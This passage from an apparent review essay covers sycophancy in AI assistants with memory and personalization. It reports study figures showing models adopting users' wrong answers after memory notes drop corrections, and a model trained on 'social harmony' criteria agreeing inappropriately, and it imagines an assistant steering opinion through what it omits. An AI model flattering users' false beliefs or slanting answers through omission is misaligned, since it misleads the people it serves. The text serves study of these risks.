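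In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy on questions with agreed answers. They simulated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception that pointed to a wrong answer, then asked a model the question. The model saw either the whole conversation or only short notes from one of three commercial memory systems. The table gives GPT-5.2's accuracy.

| What the model received | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
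|---|---|---|
| Question only | 87.9% | 94.8% |
| Full conversation | 87.9% | 89.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 85.7% | 55.7% |
| Notes from MemOS | 86.3% | 62.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 85.7% | 78.6% |

The moral questions had two options and strong agreement about which was right, so 55.7 per cent is only slightly better than guessing. The notes seem to cause much of the damage because they can keep the user's claim but leave out the assistant's correction. With Mem0, the model switched from the right answer to the user's wrong one on 43.7 per cent of moral questions when the simulated assistant had supported the user, 42.1 per cent when it had objected, and only 6.9 per cent when the user had accepted the correction.

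Correct beliefs in memory helped in the same way. When a model had first answered wrongly, notes recording a user's correct view led it to the right answer on most of the moral questions and around 40 per cent of the scientific ones. This is useful if the user is a pharmacist who has found a mistake. But the model seems to rely on the notes even when they are wrong, so the developer needs to record why a claim is in memory and whether anyone has checked it.

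The effect of a profile also varies widely between models. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests, a matching profile raised inappropriate agreement by 0.3 percentage points in Claude 4.6 Opus but by 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile that described somebody else had little effect, which suggests the models responded to the match between the user and the claim.

Other evidence suggests that personal information doesn't always have this effect. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, gave nine models random descriptions of users' age, education, personality and similar traits. On factual questions, the descriptions did not systematically make the models agree more with users' wrong beliefs. When users asked for personal advice, the models became more sympathetic in tone but were also more likely to challenge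 how the user saw the problem. But in debates, they became more open to the user's opinion.

The results may differ because of what the assistant had stored. Kelley and Riedl's descriptions covered personal traits, whereas Bensal and colleagues' notes contained the misconception itself. A record that someone is a pharmacist who likes short answers is probably safer than a record of what they think about a disputed drug. In The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, Staiman and Zhou (September 2026) similarly recommend that systems keep preferences about presentation separate from users' beliefs. They also suggest asking the same question with and without memory, and checking whether the sources, uncertainty and conclusions change as well as the tone.

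Giving everyone the same standards doesn't rule out sycophancy either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write scoring criteria for appealing values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The criteria for social harmony rewarded responses that avoided contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". A small model trained on criteria for 20 values agreed inappropriately 39.9 per cent of the time, compared with 36.9 per cent when the criteria favoured the opposite values. The researchers had chosen values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen ones gave mixed results. But a developer could easily adopt such criteria for all users without noticing the problem.

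### Separate beliefs and concentrated influence

If assistants adapt to people's beliefs, people's views of the world might gradually diverge. Kirk and colleagues compare this risk to social media feeds, which can mostly show people views they already hold. Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that an assistant which agrees with each user would reflect the full range of opinion across all its users but challenge none of them. A developer who checked only that its answers together covered every reasonable view would miss this problem.

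There is little direct evidence that this is happening. Jain and colleagues asked participants to rate explanations of US political topics that a model wrote with and without access to their conversations. On average, access did not bring the explanations closer to participants' views. But when a model could infer those views accurately, the explanations moved towards them by about 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale, compared with cases where it could not. This shows that explanations can shift towards a user's politics, but not that users' beliefs changed or that people grew further apart. Testing for those effects would require following users of different assistants for months or years.

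Remedying this with one assistant that tells everyone the same things would give its developer great influence over what people believe. Kirk and colleagues object that a few developers, and often fewer than a hundred paid raters, set the defaults for everybody. They mention that WebGPT, an earlier system, described a wedding mainly in terms of Western customs. Readers who knew no other customs would have had little reason to question the answer.

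A shared assistant also spreads its mistakes to everyone at once. Suppose ten independent assistants serve equal shares of the public, and each has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong about a question. On average, 5 per cent of people get a wrong answer, the same as if everyone used one assistant with that error rate. But the single assistant has a 5 per cent chance of misleading everybody, while the ten would almost never all be wrong together. When at least one of the ten is wrong, which happens about 40 per cent of the time, the others will usually disagree with it, so people may find the mistake.

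This argument supports having several independent developers, not tailoring facts to each user. Ten versions of the same model would share many of its errors and leave one company in control. If that company also let each version agree with its users, it would divide people's beliefs without giving up any influence. Locally governed assistants could spread control, but they would still share errors if they all relied on the same model.

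A rule against false assertions would only partly limit a developer's influence, because the developer could still shape opinion by choosing which true things people hear. An assistant that always mentioned the risks of ibuprofen but rarely those of paracetamol could change what millions of parents buy without saying anything untrue. Developers could make such selection easier to detect by publishing their rules for what to leave out and letting any user ask for the omitted information. Outsiders could then ask several assistants the same question and compare what each one omits.
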